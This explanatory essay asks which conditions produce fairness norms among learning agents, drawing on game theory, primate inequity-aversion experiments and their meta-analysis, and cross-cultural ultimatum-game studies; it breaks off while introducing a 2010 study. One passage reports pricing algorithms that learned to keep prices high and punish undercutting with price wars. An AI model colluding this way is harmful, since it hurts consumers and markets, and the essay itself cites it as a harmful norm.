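# What conditions produce fairness norms in multi-agent learning systems

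## What is a fairness norm, and what might produce one?

A fairness norm is a shared rule for dividing benefits that the members of a population follow, expect others to follow, and enforce, even with partners they have not met before. Human societies have many such rules, including rules for wages, harvests and inheritances. Multi-agent learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies several programs, called agents, learning at the same time in a shared environment. These agents often produce something together and then have to divide it, so researchers can ask under what conditions they come to divide it fairly, as biologists ask about monkeys and anthropologists about villages.

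Two agents can earn 100 points by completing a task together and nothing by working apart. One of them names the split. Suppose that after long practice it always keeps 90 and offers 10, while its partner accepts 10 or more and refuses anything less. They complete the task every time, and neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. An offer of 9 would leave the first agent with nothing, an offer of 11 would leave it with 89, and refusing 10 would leave the partner with 0. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that every division of the sum can be an equilibrium outcome of this kind. Full cooperation therefore does not determine how the agents divide the points.

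### Cooperation, equal shares, aversion and norms

Equal shares can also occur without cooperation. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. The best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in O'Connor (2019), *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Two agents that have learned always to defect therefore get equal payoffs, but only half what they would get by cooperating. They would score as high on a measure of equality alone as a pair that always cooperates.

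Inequity aversion, a negative response to unequal rewards, is different from a fairness norm. It is called disadvantageous when one gets less than the other and advantageous when one gets more. A single agent can have it without sharing a rule with anyone. A population could also keep to equal division even if few of its members mind inequality, as long as those who take more reliably end up worse off. The two are hard to distinguish in humans. O'Connor describes a debate among economists over whether people's behaviour reflects inequity aversion, which is presumably at least partly biological, or social norms of equity, which arise through culture. She says most of these economists seem to accept that some of the aversion is innate.

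A population has a fairness norm when its members act fairly even toward strangers, expect fairness from one another, and face sanctions for acting unfairly.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for insisting on strangers. It calls a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval, common to much of a society, encourages it. What is appropriate between friends depends instead on the history of their friendship, as when two people take turns paying for dinner. Two agents that split evenly after ten thousand rounds together may have only a private arrangement of this kind. Pairing each agent with a new partner would show whether they do.

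In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) calls a rule a social norm if enough people know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions: they believe that enough others follow it, and they believe that enough others expect them to follow it too. A rule for setting pay depends on what people expect of each other, since nobody would ask for a salary in proportion to education if they expected their co-workers to go by seniority. Brushing one's teeth every morning is also a regularity in behaviour, but it does not depend on such expectations because people do it whatever their neighbours do.

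Definitions differ on whether a norm requires sanctions. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) defines social norms as collective patterns of sanctioning. Bicchieri allows that some norms go unenforced, since knowing that others expect compliance is enough for some people. For software agents, requiring sanctions seems safer, because an experimenter can record every punishment but cannot observe expectations as directly.

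There is a deeper disagreement about whether behaviour alone can settle the matter. Bicchieri thinks not, for the reason that the tooth-brushing example gives. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, want a definition for AI systems that does not presuppose a human mind, and they use behaviour only. They propose three tests:

- Does variation in the behaviour shrink across the population?
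- Does the regularity disappear when the experimenter removes the agents' means of rewarding and punishing each other? (If it persists, it still counts provided that the same community once maintained it by such means.)
- Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different regularities?

The two positions are closer than they look, because Bicchieri treats expectations as dispositions, which show when circumstances change. For example, we can ask whether someone who habitually tells the truth would continue after learning that everyone else lies. An experimenter can create such a change directly in a population of programs by surrounding an agent with partners that break the rule. Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to convention in much the same way for agents with a written memory, by whether an agent's behaviour shifts to match when an experimenter rewrites its records of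 how others behaved.

Removing rewards and punishments helps avoid a common mistake, which is to count any shared behavior as a norm. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, drinking there is not a norm. Anagnou and Salge likewise do not count it as a norm when agents each learn the same best response independently. As an example of artificial agents that do sanction each other, they cite an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, who let learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars, which also shows that a norm can be harmful. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they converged on different prices.

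The demand for different outcomes in different runs seems too strict for fairness norms. A population that arrived at equal shares in every run would fail the test, however firmly its members expected and enforced them, and the three marks do not require such variation. The demand does fit some rules of division well. In survey data from over 300 Indian villages, which Anagnou and Salge take from the economist Peyton Young, almost everyone in a village divided crops between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed from village to village.

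### Two games of division

Many experiments on fairness use one of two simple games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The two agents with 100 points were playing this game.

Suppose both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other. We can then reason backwards from the last move. The responder accepts any positive offer because it is better than nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest possible amount, or nothing. This rules out both the 90–10 and 50–50 equilibria, because a self-interested responder would not carry out the threat each depends on, which is to refuse lower offers, such as 9 points in the 90–10 case.

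People play differently. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982, and thousands of studies have followed. Proposers offer around 40 to 50 percent of the sum on average, Güth and Kocher report, and acceptance rates fall quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20 percent. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, pooled 875 offers from earlier studies and found 71 percent of them between 40 and 50 percent of the sum and fewer than 4 percent below a fifth. High stakes changed this only somewhat. In an Indonesian experiment over a sum worth three months' income to the subjects, 57 percent of offers still fell in the upper range. (Averages hide differences between societies, which are considerable.)

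These choices could reflect a fairness norm or other motives. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes rejection as a costly punishment by which responders enforce fairness norms. But a responder who hates getting less than the other player would also reject a low offer, even without a norm. High offers are just as ambiguous. Given actual rejection rates, offering 40 percent or an equal split earns the proposer the most money, so a purely selfish proposer who knew those rates would do so.

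The demand game removes the proposer's advantage. Two players each claim a share of a sum, without seeing the other's claim, and receive what they claimed only if the claims fit within it. O'Connor gives a version with 10 units and three possible claims:

| | Other claims 3 | Other claims 5 | Other claims 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Claim 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
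| **Claim 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has three equilibria, which are the pairs of claims that add up to exactly 10 units: 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. The best reply to a claim of 7 is 3, since claiming more earns nothing, and the best reply to a claim of 3 is 7. So once both players are used to any of these divisions, equal or unequal, it lasts without enforcement. Two agents that both claim 5 may each have merely learned what the other claims, without having an aversion to inequality or a norm.

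### Inequity aversion and the standard of equality

Fehr and Schmidt put inequity aversion into a formula that researchers now also use for artificial agents. For two players, where x is a player's own payoff and y the other player's, the utility of the outcome is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player's utility is its own payoff, minus alpha times any shortfall against the other player, minus beta times any excess over the other player. Alpha measures aversion to disadvantageous inequity, and beta measures aversion to advantageous inequity. Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is no larger than alpha, so being behind lowers utility at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. They also assume that beta is at least 0 and below 1, because a player with a beta of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to shrink its lead.

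Suppose one player receives 2 and the other 10, with alpha at 0.5 and beta at 0.25 for both. The poorer player is 8 behind, so its utility is 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −2. The richer player is 8 ahead, so its utility is 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 8. If this were an ultimatum offer of 2 out of 12, the poorer player would do better to reject it, since rejection leaves both players with a payoff of zero and so gives it a utility of zero.

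Two inequity-averse players can still end up with unequal shares. With the same numbers, the responder's utility reaches zero at an offer of 3 out of 12 (3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0), so it will accept anything above that. The proposer's utility is 7.5 from a split of 9 and 3 but only 6 from an even split. A proposer that knows the responder's alpha therefore offers 3. In general, the responder's threshold is α/(1 + 2α) of the sum, which is always less than half, and the proposer offers an even split instead of the threshold only if its own beta is above 0.5.

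Competition can cancel the effect of inequality aversion. Fehr and Schmidt prove that in a market game where several proposers bid for a single responder, the responder gets the entire sum whatever the players' alphas and betas. No proposer can prevent the inequality by holding back, so each has reason to outbid the rest. Roth and colleagues ran this game with nine proposers in four countries. Bids rose to the entire sum within about five or six rounds, although ultimatum offers in the same countries were mostly close to half. Inferring players' attitudes from the division, or predicting the division from their attitudes, therefore requires knowing the rules of the game.

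Taking equality as the formula's neutral point is a choice. Fehr and Schmidt defend it for the laboratory, where subjects enter as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. Outside such conditions, fairness may also be judged by contribution or need. Güth and Kocher report hardly any equal splits when players had bought their roles at auction and proposers had paid about twice as much as responders. Responders got around a third, in line with what each side had paid. Societies also apply different rules to different goods. Bicchieri notes, for example, that the rules for allocating bodily organs fairly differ from those for allocating doctoral places. Most experiments with learning agents measure equality, which is reasonable when the agents did equal work or none, but an equal split may be unfair when one agent did most of the work.

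### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Each action earns a numerical reward, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value in each situation. After every try, it moves that estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced. The learning rate sets the size of this step, and a larger step gives more weight to the latest round relative to earlier ones. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one round later counts compared with the same reward now. At 0.9, a reward of 10 in the next round counts as 9 now, and at 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward.

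In the ultimatum game, this procedure pushes the responder towards accepting every offer, since accepting 10 points brings 10 and refusing brings 0. But responders learn to accept low offers only by receiving them. If responders at first refuse many low offers at random, and proposers largely stop making them as a result, responders may never learn to accept them. This problem arises when several agents learn at once, because each is part of the others' environment and an action that worked well earlier may stop working when another agent changes its behaviour. Chance events early in training can therefore determine how a population ends up behaving.

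Designers can also give an agent a built-in fairness reward, a term that lowers its reward when outcomes are unequal. The formula above works well for this. Because such an agent is inequity-averse by construction, an experiment with it can show what the aversion does, but not where aversion comes from.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a situation in text and chooses what to do. Developers train the model to imitate a vast amount of human writing, then adjust it with further training, including reinforcement learning. An agent that offers half in its first round cannot have learned this from its partner. Anagnou and Salge separate what an experimenter writes into an agent's instructions from what the model inherits through training, and they allow for regularities that a human community once maintained. The conditions that produced fairness in these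 agents may lie partly in the lives of the people who wrote the training text.

Cooperation, partner choice and repeated interaction are the main candidates for producing fairness among learning agents. Cooperation might matter because an agent that depends on joint work does better if it notices when a partner keeps most of the proceeds. Some biologists have proposed roughly this explanation for animals that cooperate with non-kin, though others dispute it. Partner choice, the ability to select, keep or leave a partner, might matter because a greedy agent whose partner can leave must offer more or work alone. Repeated interaction might matter because an agent that will meet the same partner again can refuse a poor offer now and recover the loss through better offers later. O'Connor treats reciprocity in repeated play and partner choice as routes to cooperation. The agents with the 90–10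 split already cooperate, so whether either condition also changes the split is a separate question.

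## Do animals that cooperate object to unequal rewards?

Biologists who link fairness to cooperation often start from an experiment with brown capuchins, monkeys that hunt in groups and share food. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal described it in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). Two monkeys that had learned to trade sat side by side, with mesh between them, and took turns trading with an experimenter, 25 times each per session. In each trade, the experimenter handed a monkey a small granite rock and held out an open palm. If the monkey returned the rock within 60 seconds, it received a piece of cucumber or a grape. Every monkey preferred grapes, choosing them over cucumber at least nine times out of ten. A monkey could refuse by keeping the rock or leaving the food, and some threw the rock or the cucumber out of the chamber.

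Brosnan and de Waal started with five females and five males, but only the females reacted to a partner's grape, and the main results concern those five. They went through four tests, and in all of them they could earn only cucumber. Duncan (2003), in *Yerkes study*, gives the share of exchanges that they completed:

| Test | What happens on the partner's side | Exchanges completed |
|---|---|---|
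| Equality | Partner trades for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequality | Partner trades for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | Partner gets a grape without trading | 20% |
| Food control | No partner; the experimenter puts a grape in the empty place | 55% |

Refusals rose from 5 percent in the equality test to 40 percent in the inequality test. The monkeys could have been protesting the partner's better reward or reacting to the sight of grapes, which were absent from the equality test. To separate these explanations, the experimenter ran a food control, putting the grape in an empty cage where no monkey could eat it. Refusals came to 45 percent, so the partner's better reward seems to have added nothing to the effect of seeing a grape.

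Wynne made this objection in 2004. Fletcher (2008) reports the figures behind it, which differ slightly from Duncan's. Monkeys refused 43 percent of the time when a partner got a better reward and 49 percent of the time when the grape was put in the empty place. Inequality cannot explain the 49 percent, because no other monkey was there to be better off.

Brosnan and de Waal replied the same year that refusals became more frequent over the 25 trials of a session when a partner was getting grapes, and less frequent when the grapes were merely visible. With five animals, the original analysis could not have shown this at the usual level of significance, a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) A new comparison of the trends gave a p-value below 0.001. However, it seems to treat trials, not monkeys, as the independent observations,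 so it is good evidence of a trend in these five females but weak evidence about capuchins in general.

The effort control is harder for the critics to explain. Refusals reached 80 percent when the partner got a grape without working, compared with 45 percent when nobody got the grape. Even so, a monkey that sees free grapes might stop working because it hopes to get one, not because it objects to its partner having one.

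### The cooperation hypothesis

Refusing the cucumber is an odd way to object to inequality, because the partner keeps its grape and the monkey falls further behind. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, accepting always gives the monkey higher utility. Suppose cucumber is worth 1 to the monkey, a grape is worth 3, and α, the weight on being behind, is 0.5. Accepting gives a utility of 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and refusing gives 0 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.5. If the cucumber is worth c, accepting is better by c(1 + α), so a stronger aversion to being behind only makes refusal worse. A learning agent with this formula as its built-in fairness reward would always take the cucumber.

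Brosnan and de Waal (2014), reviewing the first decade of such experiments, accept that the animals respond wrongly if the aim is to reduce inequality immediately. They note that people do the same. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps its share. People still refuse unfair offers in this game, about half as often as in the ultimatum game, even though refusing only makes them poorer.

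Their explanation is that the benefit comes later. Outside the laboratory, an animal that protests may get a larger share next time, or it may leave and find a better partner. For example, an animal might hunt with several unrelated partners, one of which regularly takes most of the meat. If the division is bad enough, a partner picked at random would probably be better. An animal that notices the imbalance and leaves can therefore make up for a lost meal over many later hunts.

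In 2011, Brosnan proposed the cooperation hypothesis, which holds that inequity aversion evolves in species whose members routinely cooperate with non-kin. Relatives share genes, so an animal loses less when a relative takes more. Sterile workers in an ant colony cannot change partners, so comparing payoffs would do them little good.

One step in this argument needs more support than it gets. To leave a bad partner, an animal has to know that it would earn more elsewhere. It can learn that by comparing what it gets from different partners, without looking at what any of them keeps. Brosnan and de Waal answer that natural selection rewards relative success, so an animal content with any gain could still lose out to competitors that gain more. That is a reason to care about everyone in the competing population, though, and the partner is only one of them. (Formal models of partner choice, which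 come later, make the role of outside options explicit.)

The evidence for the hypothesis came mainly from comparing species. In Brosnan and de Waal's review, chimpanzees, capuchins, bonobos and several species of macaque react when a partner gets a better reward, and all of them cooperate widely, in hunts or alliances. Orangutans and squirrel monkeys cooperate less with non-kin and had shown no reaction. Crows also reacted, as did domestic dogs, which descend from cooperative hunters. Cooperation was a better predictor of these reactions than relatedness between species, brain size or social organisation.

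Some cooperative species did not object to unequal rewards. Marmosets and tamarins raise their young in cooperative groups, and owl monkeys form pairs in which both parents care for the offspring. Brosnan and de Waal explain these cases by what the animals would lose by changing partners. In *Different Responses to Reward Comparisons by Three Primate Species* (2013), Freeman and colleagues found that marmosets and owl monkeys did not respond negatively when a partner received a better reward. They consider a similar explanation, which is that conflict may harm animals that raise young together more than an unfair share does. Consistent with these explanations, chimpanzees that had lived together for more than 30 years reacted far less to inequality than a similarly housed group with a shorter history.

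If this is right, cooperation alone would not be enough to produce inequity aversion. An animal would also have to be able to do without its current partner, so partner choice would be a separate condition.

Even if it were confirmed that capuchins react to a partner getting a grape, this would show only that they object to getting less themselves. Brosnan and de Waal note that human fairness applies a standard to everyone in a community, and they doubt that anyone could prove or disprove that animals have such a standard.

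Evidence that animals object to getting more than a partner is limited to chimpanzees. In one experiment, chimpanzees refused more often when rewards were unequal, whether their own was better or worse. In another, modelled on the ultimatum game, they chose between a token for an equal split and one for a split that favoured themselves. They chose the equal split more often when the partner had to agree. This is weak evidence that they dislike getting more than a partner, because a proposer that needs consent may offer more for selfish reasons. In an earlier ultimatum experiment with a different procedure, chimpanzees offered the smallest amount possible.

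### Disappointment with the food, or with the human

The main rival explanation, the disappointment hypothesis, is that animals refuse a poor reward because they could see a better one, whatever their partner received. In the food version, an animal that sees a grape expects to get it, and so finds cucumber less attractive. Earlier research on contrast effects had found something similar in animals that first receive a good reward and then a poor one.

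Engelmann, Clift and colleagues proposed the social version in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* (2017). On their account, the chimpanzee objects to an experimenter who could have given it the better food and chose not to. It compares how the experimenter treated it with how the experimenter could have treated it, so it does not have to keep track of what another chimpanzee receives. The other chimpanzee matters only because feeding it shows that the experimenter has better food to give.

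Engelmann and colleagues tested this by replacing the person with a machine. A chimpanzee pulled a tool out of an apparatus, which led to the release of two pieces of food. For the subject, the poor piece landed on a table and the good piece fell into a trap that it could not reach. On the partner's side it was the other way round. The chimpanzee then had to push the tool back in to get at the food on its table. For some chimpanzees a human placed the food, and for others the apparatus did so with nobody in the room. Each animal took part both with a partner and with the partner's side empty. The explanations predict different results:

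| Explanation | Human instead of machine | Partner present instead of absent |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | No change | More refusals |
| Food disappointment | No change | No change |
| Social disappointment | More refusals | No change |

The chimpanzees refused more often when a human distributed the food, but no more often when a partner was present (last row). Engelmann said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology (2017) that the animals form special expectations of social partners, which he regards as a step towards a moral sense.

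The study's sample is weaker than its design. Nine chimpanzees took part, and each met only one kind of distributor, so the difference between human and machine comes from comparing four animals with five. A couple of unusually stubborn chimpanzees in one group could have produced much of that difference.

Long-tailed macaques gave a partly similar result. Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023), in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, tested twelve of them and found more refusals when a human gave the food. The presence of a partner also affected refusals. That effect is compatible with inequity aversion but is not clear evidence for it, because a partner eating a grape may simply make the grape harder to ignore.

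### Pooling the data from 18 species

Single experiments with samples this small could not settle the dispute, so Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, asked other researchers for their raw data and analysed the trials together. They obtained usable data from 23 of 30 eligible studies, covering 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. Every study used an accept/reject task, in which an animal accepts or refuses a poor reward, and most used token exchange, as the 2003 experiment did.

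They classified each experimental condition by whether it involved inequality and whether it involved disappointment. A condition involved inequality if a partner was better off than the subject, through better food or less work. It involved disappointment if a better reward played a visible part in the trial, because a human handled it or a partner ate it. In the capuchin experiment, the inequality test and the effort control count as both, the food control only as disappointment, and the equality test as neither.

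Ritov and colleagues then used three statistical models to estimate how much these conditions changed the odds of a refusal. They had preregistered only the first model, so the other two were exploratory.

| What the model compares | Studies, animals | Estimate (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner better off, against all other conditions | 23, 302 | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 0.09 |
| Better reward shown, against not shown | 23, 302 | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 0.03 |
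| Partner better off, against better reward merely shown | 17, 244 | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 0.99 |

The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no effect. An estimate of 0.513 multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 1.67. If animals refused 20 percent of poor rewards when nothing better was in view, they would refuse about 29 percent when a better reward was in view.

The effect of inequality was not quite significant in the first model (p = 0.09), and leaving out one odd result from gorillas, which nobody had expected to react, raises the p-value to 0.12. In the second model, showing a better reward did have an effect. The two effects are hard to separate in either model because almost every condition with a better-off partner also has a better reward in view.

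The third model is the most informative for this reason. It includes only conditions in which the animal could see a better reward, and it estimates that the effect of a partner getting that reward is almost exactly zero.

A large effect common to all these species is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. If animals refuse 20 percent of poor rewards when better food is merely shown, the interval in the third model allows any refusal rate from about 14 to 26 percent when a partner gets that food. Averaging across species could also hide a reaction in one of them.

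For capuchins alone, the third model had only three studies and 30 animals. Its estimate was 0.332, with an interval from −0.156 to 0.830, so a partner's better reward could have more than doubled the odds of refusal without the analysis detecting it. The evidence for disappointment is no stronger within a single species. Showing a better reward had a positive but non-significant effect in both capuchins and chimpanzees, the two species with the most data, so the conclusion that disappointment explains the refusals depends on pooling the species.

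The pooled data also cannot show whether the animals were disappointed with the food or with the human. Only two of the studies used both human and machine distributors. In Pohl's press release, *Do Animals Really Understand Fairness?*, Ritov goes further and describes the refusals as a social protest at the human for "not treating them as well as they could". He may be right, but the main analysis is consistent with either explanation.

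### What the meta-analysis left out

The restriction to accept/reject tasks excluded all the dog studies, because researchers usually count how many commands a dog obeys before it stops. Researchers have often reported inequity aversion in dogs. McGetrick and Range argue in *Inequity aversion in dogs* (2018) that social disappointment cannot fully explain the dogs' behavior. Unrewarded dogs kept working longer alone than beside a rewarded partner. If they were only disappointed in the human who withheld the reward, they should have stopped just as soon when alone. Food disappointment is harder to rule out, because a partner that is eating draws attention to the food.

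Collaborative tasks were also excluded, which is a more serious gap for the cooperation hypothesis because it concerns partners who produce something jointly and then have to share it. In token exchange, the two animals do not work together. A human rewards each one separately, and neither influences what the other gets.

Some results from experiments in which animals work together suggest that they are sensitive to how rewards are divided. Brosnan and de Waal describe an experiment in which pairs of capuchins pulled in a tray with one good and one poorer reward. Pairs that took turns getting the better reward were almost three times as likely to succeed as pairs in which one monkey always took it. Across the experiment, the monkeys cooperated as often for unequal rewards as for equal ones, so they were put off by a partner who always took the better share, not by unequal rewards alone.

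*Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* found that macaques showed more stress and aggression after cooperating when they received less than another monkey, but not when they received more. The researchers could not rule out that the monkeys who got less had simply expected the larger reward, which they could see, so their reaction may not have been to the inequality itself.

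*Anything for a cheerio* reports that capuchins consistently coordinated despite unequal payoffs in an assurance game, where both players do best if both cooperate.

Two other limits matter less. Ritov and colleagues searched the literature in March 2021 and added only two later papers that came to their attention. They also failed to get data from seven eligible studies, but only one of those had reported a positive result, so the missing data probably did not hide an effect.

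Defenders of inequity aversion can also argue that details of some experiments suppressed it. In Brosnan and de Waal's review, animals reacted almost exclusively when they had to work for the reward and sat close beside each other. Schweinfurth and Call (2021) found mixed evidence in the capuchin studies and tried to trace it to differences such as the type of task. Ritov and colleagues reply that if some of these details, such as hunger and the difference in value between the foods, had suppressed inequity aversion, they should have suppressed disappointment too.

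Still, an effect that depends on such details is not robust. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, a later capuchin paper, contrasts the evidence on inequity aversion with the evidence on reciprocity. Experiments using varied methods have repeatedly found that capuchins reciprocate food sharing, whereas results on inequity aversion change with apparently minor features of the experiment or the housing. Reciprocity may be the capacity that matters most for sustaining cooperation, and an animal can practise it without comparing shares.

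### The bonobo experiments

No formal reply to the meta-analysis seems to have been published. Brosnan shared data with Ritov and colleagues and commented on an earlier draft. Shortly before the meta-analysis appeared, she had restated her position in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* (Brosnan, 2023) that individuals in some species respond negatively when a partner does better. The main contrary evidence since the meta-analysis comes from bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees that share food and cooperate with non-kin.

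In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. Their first experiment repeated a 2009 token-exchange study by Bräuer and colleagues. Both foods stood in open buckets throughout, so grapes were visible even when both animals earned carrot or apple. The bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 trials, but more often when the partner was getting grapes.

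To gain statistical power, Radovanović and colleagues added the bonobo data from 2009, which brought the sample to nine animals and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would complete an exchange were 3.25 times higher under equal than under unequal reward. They also found the effect when they analysed each dataset separately.

The bonobo result may be less reliable than it appears. The model gave each bonobo its own overall rate of refusal but assumed that inequality affected all of them equally. Ritov and colleagues let the size of the effect vary between animals, which guards against one or two strong reactors producing a significant result for the whole group. Radovanović and colleagues checked stability by dropping one pair of animals at a time, but each bonobo appeared in many pairs, so the check never removed all of one animal's data. They also describe the effect as stable in the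 text but unstable in a figure caption.

More importantly, the first experiment cannot rule out disappointment. A grape that a human picks up and hands over is different from a grape in a bucket, and a human handed over grapes only in the unequal condition. Radovanović and colleagues acknowledge this and ran their second experiment because of it. That experiment used Engelmann's design, in which either a human or a machine gives out the food, with or without a partner present.

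The same six bonobos refused most often when a machine gave the food and a partner was there to benefit. That fits inequity aversion and contradicts social disappointment, since no human was in the room to blame. But when a human gave the food, a partner's presence did not increase refusals. An animal that objects to a partner's better reward should object whether a machine or a human gives the food, and in the first experiment the bonobos had apparently objected when a human gave it. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation.

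The machine group had only three bonobos, and the researchers had to repeat the condition without a partner for them because the apparatus had not at first shown which food would have gone to the empty side. The most favourable comparison therefore compares a later test with an earlier one in three animals. The bonobo study is a good reason to test more bonobos, but it does little to change the overall conclusion across species.

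### Could the evidence have counted against the hypothesis?

Researchers in this debate can interpret the same results in opposite ways, as they have with the older bonobo data. In 2009, Bräuer and colleagues analysed the apes together and found no overall effect, although the bonobos refused more than the other apes. Brosnan and de Waal cite the study as evidence that bonobos react to inequality. Ritov and colleagues list it as a negative result for bonobos, and so left the species out of their separate analysis of animals "reported to exhibit" inequity aversion. Radovanović and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a strong effect.

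Whether a species counts as reacting to unequal rewards can thus depend on who interprets the study. Brosnan developed the cooperation hypothesis by looking at which species had reacted and proposing that cooperation was what they had in common. The same results cannot confirm the hypothesis, because it was built to fit them. Ritov and colleagues also raise this point, and they grouped species by reported reactions instead of by cooperativeness partly because they doubted that the two groupings could be told apart.

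The circularity also limits how strongly their null result counts against the hypothesis. If the reactions disappear on closer analysis, the hypothesis has no pattern left to explain and loses most of its support. But it could still be true of dogs, of joint work, or of species that nobody has tested.

The hypothesis also does not specify how much cooperation is enough to predict inequity aversion. Gorillas cooperate with non-kin to some extent and show no inequity aversion. Researchers have counted this in favour of the hypothesis because gorillas cooperate less than chimpanzees. But with no threshold set in advance, the same researchers could have cited the gorillas' cooperation as support if the gorillas had objected to unequal rewards.

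The exception for animals that cannot easily change partners makes the link between cooperation and inequity aversion even harder to disprove. It was used to explain why marmosets did not react to unequal rewards, but a later experiment reported that male marmosets do react, and only when the partner who gets the better reward is their own mate. If animals suppress inequity aversion to avoid harmful conflict, a mate should be the partner least likely to provoke it.

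A fairer test would rank animals by cooperativeness first and measure their reactions afterwards. *No evidence for a relationship between breed cooperativeness and inequity aversion* comes closer to this by comparing dog breeds, and its title gives the result. Breeds have had much less time to diverge than species, so the study could have missed a weak effect of cooperation. Even so, it tested a falsifiable prediction of the hypothesis, and the prediction failed.

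The animal evidence does not establish that cooperation with non-kin produces inequity aversion, but it leaves open whether it can. Ritov and colleagues suggest that other cooperative species may divide benefits by dominance or may be unable to track two sets of payoffs. Humans, including children, react to a partner's better reward more strongly than disappointment alone would explain in comparable procedures, so the task can detect inequity aversion where it is strong.

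### Separating a poor reward from a partner's better one

Experiments on learning agents face the same ambiguity, and need at least three conditions to resolve it. The agent must get the same poor reward in every condition. In the first, no better reward is in view. In the second, a better reward is in view but nobody gets it, like the grape in the empty cage. In the third, a partner gets the better reward. If the agent refuses more often in the second condition than in the first, that indicates disappointment. Only a further rise in refusals in the third is evidence of inequity aversion.

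In the ordinary ultimatum game, an experimenter cannot tell whether a responder objects to the proposer's larger share. When the sum is always 100, an offer of 10 always leaves the proposer 90, so a responder that refuses may object to the 90 or may have learned that refusing such a low offer tends to bring better ones later. An experimenter can separate these motives by offering 10 and destroying the other 90, or by varying the total so that an offer of 10 sometimes leaves the proposer only 10. A responder that refuses 10 equally often in every case is reacting to its own reward.

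A random draw can also play the role for language-model agents that a machine distributor plays for animals. An agent may refuse a poor offer because the text says someone chose to make it, and accept the same division if the text attributes it to a random draw. Varying the source of the offer separately from the partner's payoff would show whether the agent is responding to how another party treats it or to how much its partner gets.

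## Which social conditions go with fairness among humans?

Human societies differ in how much people cooperate outside the family, so researchers can compare societies much as biologists compare species. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players divided substantial sums, usually of money, with partners whose identity they did not know. Average offers are usually 40 to 50 percent, but in these societies they ranged from 25 percent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia.

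The researchers ranked the societies by how much economic life depended on cooperation beyond the immediate family. The Machiguenga of Peru came near the bottom because each family produces almost everything it needs, whereas whale hunting in Lamalera requires large groups of unrelated people. The researchers also ranked the societies by market integration, meaning how often people buy, sell and work for wages. Settlement size and political complexity rose with market integration, and the researchers averaged the three rankings into a market index. Average offers were 2.1 percentage points higher for each step up the cooperation ranking and 1.2 points higher for each step up the market index. Together, the two measures accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers between societies.

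This fits the cooperation hypothesis better than the animal data do. The rankings for cooperation and markets were almost uncorrelated, so the link with cooperation doesn't simply reflect a link with markets. But differences between groups made up only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers, so the two rankings explain very roughly 6 percent of that variation. The rankings were also subjective. The field researchers made them by standing in a line and swapping places until nobody needed to move, and most of them presumably knew how their own group had played.

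Proposers may make high offers simply to avoid rejection. But in roughly half of the societies, average offers were clearly above the amount that would have earned proposers the most, given how often responders rejected. In the dictator game, the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives. Orma herders in Kenya still gave 31 percent on average, the Tsimane of Bolivia 32 percent and Hadza foragers in Tanzania 20 percent, which is between 60 and 86 percent of what the same groups offered in the ultimatum game.

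### Markets and community size

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) replaced the ranking of market integration with the percentage of calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. The study covered 15 populations, from Hadza camps to Accra and rural Missouri. Participants played the ultimatum and dictator games, as well as a third-party punishment game, in which a bystander can pay to fine a player who gives too little.

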